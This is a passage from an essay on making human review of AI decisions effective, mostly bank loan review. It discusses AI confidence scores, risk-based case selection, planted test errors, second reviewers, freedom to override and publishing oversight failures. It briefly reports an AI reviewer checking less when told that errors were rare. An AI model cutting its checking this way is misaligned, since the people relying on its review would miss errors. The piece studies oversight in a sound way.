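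The model's own confidence may not be a good enough guide to whether its answer is right. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, examined the confidence score that a data-analysis system attached to its answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the score ranked the right one higher only about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then built a new score based mainly on how often the model gave the same answer when asked five times. On a second set of questions, the new score ranked the right answer higher 73% of the time, compared with 57% for the original.

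Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. Venkat and Anjali give the example of someone asking how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The model counts the rows that name the state and answers 2, but the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago, and the true answer is 213. A bank that reviewed only low-confidence cases would never look at an error like this.

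Reviewers should also check some of the cases that the AI doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining this with ordinary review. Even when the AI flagged all of those errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the combination did better because ordinary review can find errors that the AI never flags.

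In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast screening scan. A trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI scored the scans by risk, and two radiologists read the highest-risk scans while one read the rest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to an ecancer report on the trial (January 2026).

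This is strong evidence that an organisation can cut the number of reviews without missing more errors. It is weaker evidence for allocating reviews by risk, because the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and the trial did not separate the two effects. A radiologist still read every scan, and the trial compared these radiologists with other radiologists, not with the AI alone.

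Smaller caseloads may also keep people engaged. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. They accepted less of it over time even though it was always sound, apparently because evaluating it was tiring. Acceptance fell less when the AI gave no advice on some decisions. But the experiment did not test whether people caught bad advice.

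Choosing cases for review by risk costs less than reviewing everything, but a manager who needs to cut staff can abuse it by raising the threshold for "high risk". Auditors' work on internal controls seems to have deteriorated after 2007, when a new standard let them concentrate on the riskiest areas.

### Planting errors with known answers

In airport security, a method called threat image projection occasionally adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether they caught it. The EDPS suggests the method as a way to keep people alert when they oversee automated decisions, but gives no figures on how well it works.

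Reviewers probably need something like it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A 2007 follow-up found that rarity mainly made people readier to say that nothing was there, rather than worse at telling targets from other objects. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped correct this habit, even when targets became rare again. Correcting it raises detection but tends to raise false alarms too.

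Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate also matter. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average when told that 3% of drafts contained an error than when told the true figure of 30%. If people behave similarly, planted errors would give officers a reason to keep checking a model that is nearly always right.

Planted errors also let the bank measure its officers' detection rates. If an officer's detection rate is d, the chance of catching all n planted errors is dⁿ. An officer with a detection rate of 95% would catch all 60 planted errors only 4.6% of the time, and a worse officer would do so less often. If an officer catches all 60, the bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the officer's detection rate is at least about 95%. In general, a perfect result supports a rate of at least about 1 − 3/n. The approximation is rough for small tests, so the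 table gives exact values.

| Planted errors, all caught | Lowest detection rate the result supports |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 300 | 99% |

To support the same claim of 95%, an officer who misses one error needs a test with 93 errors, and an officer who misses two needs 124. The bank also has to set the number of errors in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding them until the result looked good. If several officers share the 60 errors, the result describes the group, and one of them may still be very bad at catching errors.

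An officer who overrides every recommendation will also get a perfect score, so the test must include right recommendations as well. In a mathematical model by Gan and Gan, out-of-practice reviewers who lose their automated checker catch 21.5% of errors, but they can raise this to 50.6% with no extra skill by letting their false alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%. If an officer overrides none of 300 right recommendations, the bank can be 95% confident that the officer's false override rate is below 1%.

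That is good enough for a model that is wrong in 3% of cases, because an officer who catches 95% of its errors reduces the total number of errors as long as the false override rate stays below about 2.9%. Testing a reviewer takes more cases as the model gets better. For a model that is wrong in 0.3% of cases, the limit is about 0.29%, and the officer would have to leave about 1,050 correct recommendations alone to show that their rate is below that.

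### Why obvious errors inflate the score

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose 30% of the model's real errors are glaring, such as a monthly income of $24 instead of $2,400, and the rest are subtle, such as a car loan the applicant has already paid off. An officer who catches 99% of the glaring errors but only 30% of the subtle ones has a true detection rate of 51%. If the bank plants 60 glaring errors, this officer has a 55% chance of catching them all. If that happens, the bank will claim a detection rate of at least 95%.

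Test designers can easily plant errors that are too basic. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers inserted 100 errors into ten papers, but AI models did too well on them for the test to be useful. To make harder errors, they had to delete text as well as add mistakes. In one paper, they removed the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. A bank could similarly remove the last two months of statements from a file and see whether the officer asks for them.

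Even realistic planted errors may still be easier to catch than real ones. In Venkat and Anjali's study, some automated checks stopped 70–90% of planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of wrong answers based on its overall score. The two figures measure slightly different things, and neither involves a human reviewer, but the gap is large enough to be worrying.

Gan and Gan add that planted errors only measure how well people find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The bank should therefore base many of them on real mistakes found through appeals or second checks. An outside assessor should choose the errors, because a manager whose bonus depends on the result will be tempted to choose easy ones. The fake applicants also need ordinary names and complete histories, or the officers will soon learn to recognise them.

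All this is fairly cheap. An officer who reviews files for seven hours a day, at five minutes each, gets through 84 a day. If one file in 100 contains a planted error, the officer will see 60 of them in about 14 weeks and spend five hours reviewing them. The bank must also pay someone to prepare the planted files and remove them before they affect its lending.

### A second person redoing a sample

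The simplest way to find errors that nobody thought to plant is to have a second person redo some of the cases in which the officer agreed with the model. EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who confirms or challenges the first decision and one who works without knowing what it was. The first arrangement is quicker, but it repeats the original problem because the second reviewer can rely on both the model's answer and a colleague's approval.

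Random rechecks find few errors per file, so the bank needs to recheck many files. Reviewer A missed 180 of the 300 errors in 10,000 recommendations, and Reviewer B missed 30. In a random sample of 200 recommendations that A accepted, a perfect second reviewer would find about four errors, compared with one or none for B. That difference is hardly enough to tell A from B. After 20 such samples, the totals would be about 74 and 12, and the difference would be obvious.

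Rechecking 200 cases a day at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, the work of two or three people. A recheck, like an auditor's re-performance of a control, works better for facts than for judgements about risk.

EDPS recommends a second reviewer but offers no trial results for AI review. The best support comes from auditing, where firms found more control failures after inspectors criticised their work. Audit partners who could predict which audit their firm would inspect concentrated on that one, so the bank should select cases for second review only after the officers have finished them. It should also rotate the second reviewers, since two colleagues who check each other's work may soon agree to go easy on each other.

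### Freedom to disagree

An officer who knows a refusal is wrong still has to be willing to say so. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers have the time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. It also suggests tracking the quality of their overrides and how often they refer cases to someone senior. The EDPS similarly argues that reviewers must not fear consequences for overriding the system. These recommendations are sensible, but neither source presents them as the result of a trial.

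A promise not to punish overrides does little if other rules discourage them. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that, between 2016 and 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees could reject a notice, but many processed notices without proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number issued.

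A bank also has to judge overrides fairly. Suppose an officer overrides 50 refusals and is right 80% of the time. Ten of those loans will go bad, and a manager who sees only the defaults may conclude the officer is reckless. The manager should look at all 50 and judge each on what the officer could have known at the time.

When officers are free to override the AI, some will reject more correct recommendations, and a dishonest one could approve loans for friends. The bank should therefore include overrides in its random rechecks, and treat them the same way as agreements so that officers don't see a recheck as a penalty for disagreeing.

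### Publishing the failures

A bank could publish its officers' detection and false override rates each year, so that applicants, regulators and journalists could see whether its human review worked. EDPS proposes publishing the results of tests of human oversight, but the main laws on human review don't require this, so there is little direct evidence of its effects.

The closest evidence is discouraging. Most companies with failed controls did not report the failures before restating their accounts, and those that did report them fared no better afterwards. Many small companies report failed controls year after year without fixing them. Most New York employers avoided publishing their hiring audits.

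A published rate would also be easy to manipulate. A bank that plants glaring errors could report 95% while a more honest one that plants subtle errors reports 60%, and applicants would prefer the wrong bank. A regulator could prevent this by writing the test cases itself and giving every bank a similar set, but it would have to replace the cases as they leaked. Once a bank has run the tests, publishing the rate adds little burden beyond the risk that an applicant's lawyer will use the results.

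### When the reviewer cannot beat the model

If a bank tests its officers fairly, gives them enough time, and finds that they still add more errors than they remove, paying them to review every case would be hard to justify. The bank could drop individual review, test the model itself, and spend some of the savings on appeals.

One discovery from testing the model can prevent many errors. Imagine a model that makes 30 errors in 10,000 decisions a day, 12 of them because it uses old credit reports. Reviewer A, who catches 40% of errors, would correct 12 a day but wrongly override 199 correct recommendations. A tester who noticed the pattern could have the bank buy newer reports, which would prevent the 12 credit-report errors every day without adding any. Appeals could then correct some of the other 18.

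A serious objection to testing is that it finds a fault only after the fault has affected people. EDPS also points out that people outside the tested sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, especially if the system works badly for a small group. Allegheny County's call workers noticed high-risk families while the tool was showing wrong scores, a fault that an annual test might have missed for months. Daily automatic checks of the data could catch some such faults, but only those that someone had anticipated.

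Testing the model also requires knowing the right answers. For refusals, the bank could learn these by lending to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If 90% of the refusals were right, nine out of ten of those loans would go bad, so the bank would probably want to keep the loans small. Testing for factual errors, such as debts that no longer exist, is much cheaper but misses errors of judgement.

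Appeals do not help people who never make one, and they work only if competent people hear them. In one of Gan and Gan's numerical examples, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the staff have stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. A bank that dropped individual review would face a similar danger, so its appeal officers would need regular practice on files with known answers.

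The law may also not allow a bank to remove its loan officers from the decision. A European bank that did so would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, and from December 2027 the AI Act would still require it to maintain effective oversight.

I find the case for dropping individual review fairly persuasive for loans, provided the bank has really tested its officers and wrongly refused applicants can appeal quickly. A bank can reverse a mistaken refusal next week, though the delay may be costly. The case is much weaker for decisions like Allegheny County's, where a child could be seriously hurt before anyone appealed.

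The grades in the table reflect how directly anyone has tested each feature on people reviewing AI, and how consistent the results are.

| Feature | SOX evidence | AI evidence | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement before the model's answer | Reviewers compare figures with a budget set beforehand; no separate test of its effect | Several experiments; more errors caught in some, little or no overall gain | Moderate evidence of a small or no net benefit | High: a full assessment of each case |
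| Reasons for agreeing and overriding | Paperwork grew; longer notes did not prove better checking | Recommended; indirect support from research on accountability | Weak | High for every case, low for a random sample |
| Fewer cases, chosen by risk | Costs fell after 2007, but control quality seems to have fallen too | Swedish trial with real patients; a simulation favours keeping some ordinary review | Strong in breast screening, weaker elsewhere | Saves money |
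| Planted errors | No close counterpart; auditors repeat real checks instead | Experiments on rare targets; few direct tests on AI reviewers | Strong as a measurement if the errors are realistic, moderate as a remedy | Low to moderate |
| Second person redoing a random sample | Auditors found more failures after inspectors criticised them | Recommended; little direct testing | Moderate, mostly from auditing | Low to moderate |
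| Time and freedom to override | Executives who reported weaknesses fared no better than those who stayed silent | Recommended; case studies such as Allegheny County and Robodebt | Weak to moderate | Moderate: more time and some bad overrides |
| Publishing failures | Many companies did not report failures, or reported them without fixing them | New York's hiring audits; no direct test for human review | Weak | Low, apart from legal risk |
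| Testing the model and offering appeals instead | No close counterpart | Many experiments in which people made a better model worse; little testing of the full alternative | Moderate where reviewers demonstrably add errors | Lower than reviewing every case |
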